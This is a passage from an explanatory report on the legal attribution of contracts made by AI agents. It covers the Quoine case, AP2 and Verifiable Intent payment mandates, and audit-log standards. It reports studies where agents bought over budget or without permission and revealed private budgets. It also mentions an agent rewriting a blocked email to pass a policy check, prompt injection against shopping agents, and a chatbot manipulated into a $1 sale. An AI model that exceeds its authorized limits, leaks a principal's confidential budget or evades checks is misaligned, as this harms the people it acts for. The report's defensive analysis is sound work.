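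The programmer was Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2. The evidence was that Boonen had included the preset price mainly to keep the program running and protect the firm in strange markets, and had twice lowered it, first to 50 bitcoin and then to 10. Nothing showed that Boonen had considered customers with loans or known of the breakdown before the trades. The morning after the trades, Boonen emailed Quoine under the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". The majority gave the email little weight because it came after the contracts, and thought it suggested surprise rather than a plan.

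Jonathan Mance, who dissented, treated the email as central. Mance agreed that there was no mistake about a term, but would have let Quoine undo the trades in equity. Mance asked what Boonen, or anyone in that position, would have thought if they had known the circumstances of the trades, and concluded that any trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. Mance described computers as "outworkers, not overlords", and saw no reason why using them should remove a protection that human traders have. It also mattered to Mance that nobody had shown that undoing the trades would harm B2C2 or an outsider.

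Mance's test is easier to apply because it requires little evidence beyond the trade and the market price. The majority objects that it lets a party review a deal after agreeing to trade without reviewing it first. That objection is persuasive for ordinary bad bargains, but less so when the price is 250 times the market price and both sides recognize the error within hours.

### Learned systems after Quoine

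The majority's reasoning depends on the program doing only what its programmer set it to do. A language model's developers don't choose the price a particular agent offers, and they probably know nothing about the sale. The trial judge expected the law to develop, especially for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* addresses this problem for systems that run without a human in the loop.

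If a court considered only what the people who trained the model knew, it would almost never find knowledge of a mistake, and a party could keep any windfall its agent obtained. The majority's approach can avoid this result because it also counted the knowledge of "the person running the algorithm". For an AI agent, that would be whoever wrote its instructions or watched its deals. The useful records would be those instructions, any changes to them, and the alerts that reached a human before the deal closed. An instruction to look for sellers who had misplaced a decimal point would be strong evidence of exploitation.

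An agent built on a language model may write, before it accepts, that the other side's price looks like an error, which Boonen's program could not do. Under the majority's approach, this text counts as a person's knowledge only if someone read it in time. Under Mance's approach, or the second condition of article 8, it could help to show that the error was obvious. Courts have not yet settled the point, but a firm that keeps its agent's written reasoning should expect opponents to ask for it.

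### Strict attribution and its critics

*The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), by Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, makes a general case for holding users responsible for what their software does. Much of the law depends on what someone intended, and AI programs have no intentions in the human sense. If that were a defense, a company could escape responsibility by replacing an employee with a program. Ayres and Balkin propose judging the program's behavior by objective standards, such as reasonable care or strict liability, and holding the people and organizations that deploy it responsible for meeting them. Their main examples are defamation and copyright, so strict attribution in contract is an extension of their argument.

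The extension is natural because contract law already judges people largely by what they appear to have agreed. The user chooses the agent, sets its limits and takes the profit, while the counterparty sees only its messages. A general right to disown surprising deals would also invite abuse. For example, if an agent agreed to buy 100 lots of steel for later delivery, its user could keep the contracts on which the price rose and call the others malfunctions.

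Critics can reply that the user of a learned system often has little control over it. A shopper cannot inspect or test the model, and may be unable to forbid a clause they did not anticipate. The Hangzhou ruling gives these critics some support, but nobody had deployed the app in that case to make deals. A seller has a much better reason to rely on what an agent accepts when a customer has sent that agent to buy something.

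Unpredictability alone is also a weak defense, because anyone who uses a language model knows, or should know, that it sometimes does odd things. An odd result is therefore foreseeable in kind, even if nobody could predict the details. If unpredictability alone excused the user, no counterparty could safely deal with these agents. The argument for a defense is much stronger when the counterparty could see that something was wrong or caused it, as Chris Bakke did when he got a car dealership's chatbot to agree to sell him a Tahoe for $1.

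Malfunctions are harder cases because the user and the seller may both be blameless when a message is corrupted or an account is hacked. It usually makes sense to put the loss on the user, who can choose a better provider or seek compensation from the one at fault. That reasoning is weaker for a consumer whose contract with the provider excludes most compensation. It does not apply when the message came from an impostor who never had access to the user's agent, because sending it was not the user's act.

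Article 8 is a sensible compromise because it protects a counterparty who had no reason to suspect anything, but it makes cases more expensive to prove. Strict attribution requires evidence only of who used the agent and what it sent, while a defense based on what each side expected also requires evidence of instructions, settings, market practice and the other side's internal files.

### Agreeing on the rules beforehand

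Businesses that deal with each other regularly can avoid some of this uncertainty by contract. The European Law Institute, a research body that drafts proposals for legal reform, is working with UNCITRAL on standard terms for such businesses. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft dated May 28 that the institute has not yet approved. The terms could go into a framework agreement between two firms or the rules of an online marketplace.

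Under the draft, the parties first decide which agents they will accept. They can list particular systems, set technical or functional requirements, or allow any suitable system. Each side then promises that its agent's settings match the limits in the agreement. If one side uses a system that doesn't qualify, the parties can treat this as a breach, leave the matter to general law, or hold that side to the system's actions and make it cover the other's losses.

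The draft offers three definitions of an "unexpected outcome": an action outside the contract's limits, one the parties could not reasonably expect, or one that departs from the settings the user chose. The first is the easiest to prove because both sides have the contract. Proving the third requires a trustworthy copy of one side's settings.

Under the basic attribution rule, each party bears the legal effects of its own agent's actions. The draft gives four ways to handle exceptions.

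| Option | Effect of an unexpected action | What the agent's user must be able to prove |
|---|---|---|
| A | It does not bind the user. | The action meets the contract's definition. |
| B | The user may object, and the parties may then agree to set the action aside. | The user could not reasonably have expected the action, gave prompt notice and obtained the other side's agreement. |
| C | It does not bind the user, who must promptly tell the other side whether it rejects or accepts the action. | The action meets the definition, and the user sent the notice promptly. |
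| D | It does not bind the user, but only if the user promptly rejects it. | The action meets the definition, and the user rejected it in time. |

Option A lets a buyer wait to see whether a strange deal turns out to be profitable. Option D largely prevents this, because silence makes the deal binding. Option C also requires notice, but the draft doesn't specify what happens if the user sends none, or whether the time for "prompt" notice starts when the agent acts or when the user discovers the action. Parties who use these terms should specify both.

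They should also add a clause on records, because Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner include none. At a minimum, each side could promise to keep the complete exchange, every version of the agreed limits and the notices. The clause could also require both sides to exchange copies when a dispute begins, and specify which copy prevails if the copies differ. A firm whose agent runs on another company's system needs a matching right to obtain that company's logs.

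Such terms work only if they become part of the contract. Quoine had warned in a risk statement on its website that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", which was exactly the problem it faced. All five judges agreed that the statement was not part of its contract with B2C2.

The draft is for businesses, and consumer versions would have to satisfy the rules against unfair terms. In 2025 the institute adopted separate model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts. These rules cover the supply of the assistant as well as the contracts it makes.

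### The reorder duty

In the chair purchase, the firm is unlikely to avoid the duty to reorder every year by arguing that no employee saw it. If the seller's agent sent an offer containing the clause and the firm's agent accepted the whole offer, UETA section 14 allows a contract to form without human review, and section 9 probably makes the acceptance the firm's act. The order of the messages matters more, because a clause that arrived after the acceptance would ordinarily be only a proposal to change the deal. Section 10 would help the firm only if the message changed in transmission, for example if the clause appears in the seller's copy but not in the firm's.

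If a court borrowed agency rules, the firm would have a better argument. It authorized the purchase of up to 200 chairs, and a matching reorder would bring the total to 400. The firm can argue 200 was the limit for the whole task. The seller can reply that the firm sent an agent to negotiate terms of supply and never disclosed a limit. If a manager then read the clause, kept the chairs and said nothing, the firm may have ratified the entire deal, including the reorder.

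In a country with article 8, the firm could challenge only the reorder clause. It would have to show that it could not reasonably have expected its agent to accept such a duty, which would be difficult if yearly reorders are common in the furniture trade. It would also need evidence of what the seller knew. A message from the firm's agent describing the order as a one-time purchase would be strong evidence, since the seller's side would have learned from it that the firm did not expect to buy again.

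Mistake is a weaker defense. Under the majority's reasoning in the Singapore Court of Appeal, the firm was mistaken about how its own agent would behave, not about a term. Even Mance's test might not help, because an annual reorder is unwelcome but doesn't look absurd the way a price 250 times too high does. The firm's position would change if the seller had told its agent to put the duty where buyers' agents tend to overlook it, but the proof would be in the seller's instructions to its agent, which the firm doesn't have.

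If the two firms had adopted the institute's draft terms, the outcome would depend largely on the definition they chose. A framework agreement limited to single purchases would put the reorder outside the permitted use. A definition based on the buying firm's own settings would reopen the argument over what "up to 200 chairs" meant. Under option D, the buying firm would also have to object promptly. If it first complained when the seller asked for the second year's order, it would have to explain why nobody had read the contract for a year.

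## Recording what the human authorized

The firm in the chair purchase told its agent to buy "up to 200 chairs" and left no record of whether that ruled out later orders. A good record of authorization should make it possible to show that a principal gave an instruction they now deny, and to show the instruction's limits when a counterparty claims it was broader. People give agents authority in several ways, and the resulting records differ greatly in how useful they are for either purpose.

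### Prompts, settings, tokens and mandates

A chat prompt preserves the principal's own words, including wishes that a form might not have a field for. But it may be vague, and the main copy is usually in the operator's log, which the operator could change. A settings page is more precise and might show, for example, a cap of $500 a month. However, today's page proves little about last month's cap unless the operator keeps dated versions.

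Most access tokens come from OAuth, a standard that lets an application into an account without sharing the password. *Agentic JWT Protocol* (2025) is a proposal submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards and accepts drafts from anyone. It points out that OAuth relies on an application faithfully representing what its user wants, which is doubtful once an agent plans its own steps. Another IETF draft adds that such standards govern access for a session, but not what an agent may do at the moment it acts.

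A signed mandate states the agent's limits in a form that the other side's software can check before the sale. It is the best of these records for proving those limits, but it covers only what someone entered in its fields.

| Record | What it can prove later | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chat prompt | What the principal asked for, if the copy is reliable | The exact limits, and whether the counterparty knew of them |
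| Settings page | The standing limits on a given date, if dated versions exist | Whether the principal wanted this purchase |
| Access token | That the agent had permission to use an account | What the agent was supposed to do there |
| Signed mandate | Which limits a key approved, and that nobody has changed them | Anything the mandate omits, and who controlled the key |

### AP2's roles and mandates

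AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase among five roles. The Shopping Agent finds the goods and assembles the order. The Merchant sells the goods, and the Merchant Payment Processor handles the payment. The Credential Provider, such as a digital wallet, supplies the means of payment. The Trusted Surface is the screen on which the user reads and approves the authorization. One company can fill several or all of these roles.

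The Trusted Surface must use deterministic code and may not hand any of its work to a language model. The security notes in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* base this rule on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in a message gives an agent new instructions. They therefore treat every agent as a potential attacker. Without a separate screen, a compromised agent could show the user one purchase and get approval for another. The checks on mandates must also run in deterministic code, even if the merchant negotiates through an agent.

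AP2 splits the authorization into two mandates. A Checkout Mandate covers what the user is buying and goes to the merchant. A Payment Mandate covers the payment and goes to the Credential Provider, the payment processor and, if there is one, the card network. Either mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase the agent has not yet found, while a closed mandate approves a specific order or payment.

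Many web pages describe Intent and Cart Mandates instead. According to the documentation for FARIGATE, a system for checking agent payments, those names come from publicity for version 0.1. Open and closed Checkout Mandates now do roughly what Intent and Cart Mandates did.

### Buying with and without the user present

When the user is present, the agent assembles an order and the merchant returns a signed copy. The agent drafts the two closed mandates and passes them to the Trusted Surface, which displays them, confirms the user's identity (with a fingerprint, for example) and signs them. The Credential Provider checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token. The merchant then checks that the Checkout Mandate matches its current order, and the processor checks that the payment belongs to that order. Both mandates contain the hash of the merchant's signed order, so nobody can attach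 the payment approval to a different order.

A user who will be absent approves open mandates beforehand. These contain the limits and the public key of the agent that may use them. Once the agent finds a suitable order, it signs the closed mandates with its own key and presents them with the open ones. The merchant and the payment firms compare the closed mandates with the limits. If their software encounters a limit it doesn't recognize, the check must fail, and the merchant can ask the user to come back and approve the order directly.

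AP2's sample purchase is a pair of gold sneakers. The open mandates allow one pair in women's size 9 from one shop, for up to $200, and expire after an hour. The shop charges $199, and the agent signs both closed mandates within 20 seconds of the user's approval.

The value of the user's approval as evidence depends on who holds the signing key. In one arrangement, an outside issuer gives the user a credential, and the Trusted Surface signs with the user's key. In the other, the agent's provider gets the user's consent on its own screen and signs with its own key. The sneaker sample appears to use the second, because its open mandates carry a key labelled "agent-provider-key-1".

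That may satisfy a shop that trusts the company. It is much weaker evidence in a dispute between the user and the company, because the signature is then only the company's own statement that the user agreed.

### Receipts and dispute checks

After accepting or rejecting a Checkout Mandate, the merchant must return a signed Checkout Receipt, and the payment processor does the same with a Payment Receipt. Each receipt contains the issuer, the time, the result and the hash of the corresponding closed mandate. Receipts for rejected mandates are useful too, since they can show that a limit worked.

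In a dispute, AP2 requires five checks:

1. Verify the Checkout Mandate by the merchant's rules, which cover the signatures, the hash of the order and every limit on it.
2. Recompute the hash of the merchant's signed order instead of relying on the stored one.
3. Confirm that the Checkout Receipt contains the hash of the closed Checkout Mandate.
4. Verify the Payment Mandate and confirm that it refers to the same order.
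5. Confirm that the Payment Receipt contains the hash of the closed Payment Mandate.

If everything matches, the checks show that the approval, the order and the receipts belong together and that nobody has altered them. AP2 then also accepts the mandates as evidence of what the user and each role saw. That is a little too strong, because the screen may not have displayed a clause prominently, or at all if the order only linked to the merchant's terms.

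The checks also need the original signed files, because nobody can recompute the hashes from a printed summary. The merchant may hold only part of the open mandate because, to protect privacy, the agent reveals only what a given check requires, such as the one approved shop that is making the sale. A principal who may need the full list of approved shops later should keep a copy. AP2 does not specify how long the parties must keep these files, how one party gets them from another, or how to use them to decide a dispute. Who bears the loss depends on other rules, such as those for chargebacks, which reverse disputed card payments.

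### What Verifiable Intent adds

Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, is designed to work with AP2 and focuses more on who gave the instruction. Fourez (2026) describes it in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* as a single record that links the cardholder's identity, their instructions and the resulting purchase.

Mastercard's draft specification, *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), builds this record from signed layers. The Credential Provider signs the top layer, which identifies the user and the key on their device and lasts about a year. The user's device signs the second layer. If the user is present, this layer contains the final order and lasts about 15 minutes. If not, it contains the user's limits on the agent and lasts between 24 hours and 30 days. In that case, the agent signs a third layer, which lasts about five minutes and has one part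 for the payment network and another for the merchant. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group to which Google donated AP2, adds that the consumer must complete a biometric step before the agent can buy.

A shopper who denies giving the instruction would therefore have to explain a signature from a key that their own Credential Provider had linked to them. AP2 permits a similar chain but also allows the agent's provider to sign for the user. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol addresses the separate question of which agent is contacting the merchant.

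Mastercard admits in the draft that software can enforce limits on the amount, the payee and the merchant, but that the product's name, brand, color and size only provide context. If "black" appears only in one of those context fields, an agent could buy orange chairs without failing a check. Mastercard also says the draft leaves out key management and dispute resolution. Someone else will therefore have to write the rules for resolving disputes, although Fourez promises that a clear audit trail will let everyone resolve them quickly and fairly.

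An IETF draft points out that Verifiable Intent's limits all concern the transaction, and proposes another type of limit for conditions in the agent's environment. This addition would still not address unwanted contract terms. Mastercard itself says that turning delegated intent into enforceable limits is the decisive challenge.

### How well agents follow their instructions

Signed limits matter partly because agents don't always obey plain instructions. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had pairs of agents negotiate over 50 products, which included electronics, vehicles and real estate. They gave each buyer a budget and instructed it to reject any deal above that amount. Nine models played both buyer and seller, against one another and against copies of themselves. The five budget levels ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the seller's estimated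 cost, and each negotiation could last up to 30 rounds. GPT-4o extracted the price from each round and judged whether the buyer had accepted.

All nine models sometimes bought over budget. The rate was 11.76% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 6.25% for GPT-3.5, 2.73% for OpenAI's o3, 1.69% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.36% for GPT-4o-mini. Models overspent only when their budgets were below the retail price. One of those budgets was below even the seller's cost, so the buyer should usually have refused the deal. Sellers also broke their instruction not to sell below cost, at rates from 0.31% to 7.91%.

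Some buyers with generous budgets stayed within them but paid more than the retail price. This often happened after the seller asked for the budget and the buyer revealed it, despite an instruction to keep it private unless necessary. The seller then based its offers on that figure. A spending cap can therefore hurt the principal if the counterparty learns it. AP2 offers some protection because the cap belongs in the Payment Mandate, which is not addressed to the merchant. However, an agent can still reveal the cap in conversation.

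Newer models are much better at obeying an explicit spending limit. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) tested sixteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on shopping cases based on real reviews of clothes and hotels. Each case stated the most the user would let the agent spend without asking. When an otherwise suitable item cost 20% more than that, the models went ahead only 0.4% of the time.

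The agents did far worse with unstated limits. Fifteen people played the shopper and decided whether the agent should buy automatically, ask first or not buy. The models' instructions said that the user had delegated the purchase and did not want interruptions unless necessary. Depending on the model, the agents bought in 39% to 87% of the cases in which the person had withheld permission.

The researchers then gave each model a written policy based on that person's answers. This reduced the rates to between 11% and 48%, but the models also missed 36% of the purchases the person would have allowed, up from 15%. The cases were artificial and the fifteen people often disagreed, so the exact rates may not carry over to real shoppers, but the contrast with the explicit price limit is still large.

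Budgets that cover several items are harder. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026) tests whether agents can fill a basket within a budget using coupons, and the best of 22 configurations succeeded on 61.2% of 291 tasks. That score covers the whole task, so it doesn't show how often agents overspent. *Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing* (2026) describes a clearer case, where an agent had $1,000 to furnish an apartment. It clicked through the site choosing items one by one, and stopped only after it had exceeded the budget. A short program avoided the problem by computing the total for each combination and choosing only among those within the budget.

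Ordinary code should therefore check limits even when the model is good. A 0.4% failure rate is low for one shopper, but a dishonest seller could keep trying until a purchase went through. Code that compares $28,400 with $30,000 gives the same answer every time, whatever the other side's agent writes, and anyone can repeat the comparison later, which makes it good evidence.

### The chair purchase as an open mandate

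The built-in limits in an AP2 mandate can't fully express the firm's instruction. The limit on goods requires an exact quantity, so it can't express "up to 200". A built-in limit can cap the payment, but none can cap the price of each item. The closest mandate is for exactly 200 chairs at a total of at most $30,000.

| Part of the open mandates | Value | Result for the seller's order |
|---|---|---|
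| Product | The seller's code for one chair model | Passes, since the order lists only that model |
| Quantity | 200 | Passes, since the order is for exactly 200 |
| Merchant | A list of approved furniture sellers | Passes, since the seller is on the list |
| Payment | At most 3,000,000 US cents | Passes, since $28,400 is 2,840,000 cents |
| Agent | The public key of the firm's agent | Passes, since that key signed the closed mandates |
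| Expiry | March 10, a week after signing | Passes, since the agent bought on March 6 |

Small errors in drafting a payment limit can have large effects. AP2 defines the limit in cents, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. Software that read a limit of 3,000,000 cents ($30,000) as dollars would allow a hundred times too much. The limit also applies to the whole payment, including tax. With 8% sales tax, the order would come to $30,672 and fail because it exceeds the $30,000 limit, even though each chair costs less than $150.

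The seller's signed order also requires the firm to reorder every year. AP2's two built-in limits on orders cover merchants and items, so neither one checks the reorder requirement, and the order passes. The firm now has a valid mandate attached to an order it did not want.

AP2's limit on recurring payments only controls how often an agent may reuse a Payment Mandate. This mandate will have expired long before the next order, so the agent can't use it to pay again. Its expiry doesn't cancel the contractual duty, and the seller can still send an invoice.

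The mandate helps the firm a little because it specifies exactly 200 chairs and lasts only a week, and the seller's software had to check both limits. The seller can reply that these limits describe only the first order and that the firm could have prohibited any other orders.

To do so, the firm could define its own limit. AP2 allows this if the limit has a unique name, a data format and a rule for checking it. The limit might require the merchant's order to show zero in a field for future purchases. A merchant whose software doesn't support the limit would have to reject the mandate, and a person could then review the order. A merchant who entered zero but required reorders in the fine print would have signed contradictory statements, which would be useful evidence for the firm.

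The firm could also limit the agent to contract terms whose hashes match versions its lawyers have read. The code enforcing this limit would not need to interpret the terms, but it would reject even harmless edits, so this approach suits regular suppliers better than one-time sellers.

### Vague instructions

Few people will draft limits this carefully. In AP2, the agent works out what the user wants and drafts the mandate, but the protocol doesn't specify how. If the firm asked for "a one-time order" and its agent left out "one-time", the signed mandate wouldn't show the omission, so the firm should also keep the original prompt. The prompt would probably help more in a claim against the company that supplied the agent than against a seller who saw only the mandate.

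When an instruction is vague, such as "get some decent chairs", the agent should propose specific limits and ask the human to approve them. Shimizu and colleagues found that people often want to be asked before a purchase even when nothing looks wrong. When the items were suitable, returnable and normally priced, with good product information, people still withheld permission to buy without asking in 37 of 63 responses.

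Using 30 to 40 of a person's answers, the researchers' simple statistical model predicted whether that person would allow an automatic purchase in the remaining cases, with a median accuracy of 79%. Only one person gave enough answers to test whether predictions carried over between types of purchase. For that person, a model trained on answers about clothes predicted answers about hotels badly, and vice versa. Even an accurate prediction is poor evidence of authority, because it shows what the person would probably have approved rather than what they did approve.

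Some judgments are also too vague for ordinary code to make. Shimizu and colleagues tested a separate model that checked whether the product information answered the user's concern before a purchase went through. It stopped every purchase where that information was missing or contradictory. Under the most permissive instructions, it asked for 181 confirmations, while a rule of always asking required 657. The researchers had built the gaps and contradictions into the test, so real shops will be harder for the model. A misleading product page might also fool it, so it is a useful addition to fixed limits but a poor replacement for them.

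### Changed minds and repeated use

A principal may change their mind after signing. AP2 recommends that mandates expire as soon as the task allows and that shopping agents let users manage active ones. But its list of merchant checks doesn't include whether the user has withdrawn the mandate. If the firm cancels on March 5 and the agent buys anyway on March 6, the mandate still passes those checks. With Verifiable Intent, this problem could last up to 30 days.

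A firm that withdraws an agent's authority would need to prove when it did so and who knew. In agency law, apparent authority can continue after the principal has ended actual authority, as long as the counterparty reasonably believes the agent still has actual authority. A court that applied this rule to AI agents might protect a seller who never heard about the cancellation. A dated notice to the seller would therefore be better evidence than a private message to the agent. The firm should also disable the agent's signing key, so that the agent can't sign new commitments even if the model doesn't follow a request to stop.

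An IETF draft on transaction tokens would let the issuer revoke a single token by marking it on a status list. Sellers would have to check the list just before accepting an order, and a record of that check would help them show they acted in good faith.

An agent could also use one mandate twice. If two sellers accepted the same open mandate, the firm might owe money for 400 chairs. AP2 forbids the agent from presenting a mandate again until it receives a signed rejection receipt, and requires that these receipts be protected from tampering by the agent's language model. Payment firms may refuse overlapping mandates but don't have to. A seller can't easily detect the reuse alone, because it doesn't see orders placed elsewhere.

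### Passing authority to a second agent

The firm's agent might ask a specialist agent to find the chairs. The current version of AP2 doesn't cover this kind of delegation. Its open mandates name a particular agent's key, so the specialist can't complete the purchase with its own key. If the first agent signs for the specialist, the mandate won't show that the specialist chose the deal. If the two share a key, nobody can tell from the signature which one acted.

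Limits can also weaken or diverge as agents pass an instruction along, a risk that an IETF draft on the security of such instructions calls "intent drift". "One order of 200 chairs for at most $30,000" might reach the specialist as "200 chairs for about $30,000". The firm would then need both messages to show which agent introduced the error.

The IETF draft on transaction tokens proposes a signed chain in which each agent can only narrow the authority it received. The first agent could lower the cap to $29,000, for example, but could not raise it. For now, the safest arrangement is for the specialist to only recommend offers, so that the first agent's code can check each one against the original mandate before signing anything.

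## What the agent's log must contain

A mandate records what the firm allowed its agent to do. To find out what the agent did, the parties will usually start with its log. The harness, the code that runs the model and calls tools for it, normally writes this log as the agent works. Engineers design most of these logs to find faults and track costs, and a log can do both well without recording anything the agent promised.

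### Five properties of a usable log

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes five properties that an agent's records need before an outsider can work out what the agent did, whether it broke a rule and who was responsible.

Action recoverability means that the log contains the agent's important actions in enough detail to reconstruct them. Suppose an agent makes ten tool calls and an investigator needs five details about each. A log that lists all ten calls but records only the tool's name and the time of each call covers 100% of the actions and 40% of the details. It might show that the agent ordered something, but not what it ordered.

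Lifecycle coverage means that the log also records context such as failed attempts, retries, approvals and handoffs to other agents. In the paper's example, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the new version. If the log contains only the email that went out, nobody can tell whether the agent satisfied the check or got around it.

Policy checkability means that the log contains enough information to test whether the agent followed a rule. Nian and colleagues limit this to rules that software can check, such as a requirement that a person approve a tool before the agent uses it. Their framework doesn't cover a rule like "accept no unusual obligations", which takes judgment to apply.

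Responsibility attribution, in the technical sense used here, means tracing an action from the component that carried it out back to the person who started the task. If the firm's agent asks a specialist agent to find the chairs, the log should show both agents. Tracing an action this way doesn't decide who is legally liable, as Zhao points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), a follow-up to the framework.

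Evidence integrity is protection against unnoticed changes to the log. Nian and colleagues rank it on four levels, from no protection to digital signatures. The other four properties depend on it, because even a very detailed log is weak evidence if the operator could have rewritten it.

The paper formally defines a system as auditable if its scores for these properties reach thresholds chosen for its use, but gives no guidance on where to set them. Averages are also a poor fit for contract disputes, since a log could preserve 99 of 100 messages and lack only the acceptance.

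### How one missing field can make a rule undecidable

Nian and colleagues prove that a log can't show whether an agent followed a rule if none of the relevant entries contains a piece of information needed to test that rule. Recording more events without that information doesn't help. For example, suppose a firm requires a manager to approve every order above $20,000, but its log has no field for approvals. The log could hold detailed entries for 5,000 orders and still not show whether a manager approved any of the large ones.

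The proof takes one step. A rule is decidable only if the relevant entries together contain every field it requires, so it is undecidable if a required field is missing from all of them. The researchers admit that this is "not a deep result", but in practice it means that the person who designs the log decides, perhaps years before a dispute, which questions people can use it to answer.

The proposition is too strict for some rules with several conditions. If a rule requires both a price of at most $150 and a manager's approval, a log showing a price of $160 proves a violation even without the approval field. Proving that the agent complied still requires both fields.

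A verdict of "undecidable" is also different from a verdict of "violated". In a teaching example Zhao constructed, a firm's policy requires a person to approve certain emails before its agent sends them. For one email, the agent's log shows no approval, and the firm has lost the server log that would have recorded it. Zhao argues that an auditor would be wrong to report a violation, because someone may have approved the email even though no record of the approval survives.

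### Measurements of the problem and of possible solutions

Nian and colleagues support their argument with three sets of measurements, all made with software they built. In one, their program Agent Audit scanned the code of six open-source agent projects for security weaknesses. It reported 617 and rated 269 of them critical. About 64% of the findings concerned tools that accept input from the language model without checking it.

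These are security problems rather than gaps in logs, so they are only indirect evidence about the quality of records. The researchers reason, plausibly, that projects with such weaknesses are unlikely to produce trustworthy records. The count may also include many false alarms. When a later version of the program scanned OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, it produced 680 findings, and automatic sorting dismissed 615 as probably false, mostly because they concerned deliberate design choices.

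A test of Aegis is more relevant to commitments. Aegis is a program that intercepts tool calls before they run and checks their arguments (the values the agent passes to the tool, such as a quantity and a price) against the operator's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It also writes a signed record with the tool's name, the full arguments, the result, the time and the decision.

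Over 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and only 1% of calls were delayed by more than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so the median delay is less than 1% of even a fast response. This is good evidence that speed is no reason to leave a call's arguments out of a log. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a small set the researchers had selected, and raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. However, it recorded only part of the chain of delegation, so its record of a specialist agent's purchase might not show who had asked for it.

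The recovery experiments tested what investigators can still learn when the logs are gone. Groups of four to six agents produced a joint text, with a faint statistical pattern built into each agent's choice of words. Someone with the right keys could attribute 82% to 87% of the tokens (words or parts of words) to the correct agent. In a separate test with all agent identifiers removed, the method scored 21.5% to 24.5% for identifying agents, compared with at most 4.2% for other methods. That result is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't define the score, and picking one of four to six agents at random would be right 17% to 25% of the time.

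This method would rarely help with a disputed purchase. The seller would have to build the pattern into its agent beforehand, and the agent's messages usually come from a known account anyway. The method also can't recover a price or clause that is missing from the surviving text.

### What current log formats leave out

Several groups are drafting standards for agent logs, though mostly for access control, regulatory compliance or software monitoring rather than contract disputes. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, describe how agents should identify themselves and get permission to act. An IETF working group adopted their draft in September 2026 under the name AIMS (AI Identity Management System). The July text of the IETF draft requires audit logs to record at least seven things:

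1. The agent's verified identity
2. The user or system it acts for, if there is one
3. The tool or resource it wants to use
4. The action it requests, and whether the system allows it
5. The time, and a number that links related entries
6. Any risk assessment that influenced the decision
7. Any later withdrawal of access or other remedy, and the reason

For the chair purchase, these fields might show that the firm's agent asked to place an order through the seller's ordering system and got permission, but they would not show the quantity, price or terms. Zhao explains that this is because the minimum fields include the action but not its arguments, and notes that guidance from the security organization OWASP does ask developers to log the arguments. An operator can follow AIMS and record more, but one that records only the minimum will have little evidence of what its agent agreed to.

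*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), also an IETF draft, proposes a more detailed format. Each entry has 12 required fields, including the agent's version, the type of action, its outcome, and whether the logging software wrote the entry before or after the action. That last field is useful because an entry written after an order can't prove that a spending check came first.

In Sharif's format, entries for tool calls must include a hash of the arguments. To protect privacy, the format forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log, so an operator that wants to keep them must store them in a separate system. In Sharif's sample log of a £500 payment, the amount appears only in an optional field for estimated costs, and no readable field shows who received the money.

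A hash can identify the right document among a few candidates. If a seller has used ten versions of its terms, anyone who has all ten can hash them and see which one matches the hash in the log. But if the text of a negotiation is lost, nobody can reconstruct it from its hashes.

OpenTelemetry is a widely used open standard for monitoring software, and its conventions for AI agents are still in development. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* recommends recording the number of tokens in the model's input and output. Recording the text itself and the agent's standing instructions is opt-in, so a log might show that the agent sent the seller 180 tokens but not what it agreed to. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* includes the arguments of tool calls in the same opt-in chat history. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader*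 adds that the conventions identify which software ran but not who authorized it.

| Information | AIMS minimum | Agent Audit Trail | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Verified identity | Identity and version | Identity and version, if available |
| Principal | Yes, if there is one | No dedicated field | No dedicated field |
| Messages | No | Optional hashes | Full text, opt-in |
| Arguments of tool calls | No | Hash | Full text, opt-in |
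| Terms of the deal | No | No dedicated field | No dedicated field |
| Authorization | The decision to allow or refuse | Optional references to the policy and an earlier approval | No dedicated field |
| Model | No | Optional | Model requested and model that answered |
| Time | Yes | Yes, and whether the entry came before or after the action | Start and end of each operation |

Other IETF drafts address some of these gaps. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a format for the conversations themselves, which is closer to what is needed to resolve a contract dispute. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* calls for records that link what the user intended, what the agent had permission to do and what it did.

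### What to record for a commitment

A log meant to settle disputes should keep the following for every deal.

| Field | What to keep | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | The exact text in both directions, in order, with attachments | A summary can omit a condition or an invented fact |
| Terms | The version name, the hash and a saved copy of what the agent received | A website may change its terms without changing the version name |
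| Acceptance | The message, click or request that closed the deal, and the offer it answered | A payment or a friendly reply may not be an acceptance |
| Mandate | The hash of the signed mandate, and the result of each check | It shows which limits applied at the time |
| Tool calls | The tool, its full arguments and its response | An agent's description of an action may be wrong |
| Retries | Every failed attempt, with the order number it used | Two requests may be one order sent twice |
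| Human approvals | Who approved, what they saw and which order the approval covers | A bare "approved" could refer to an earlier price |
| Versions | The exact model, prompt, harness, tool definitions and settings | They help to show whether a change caused the problem |
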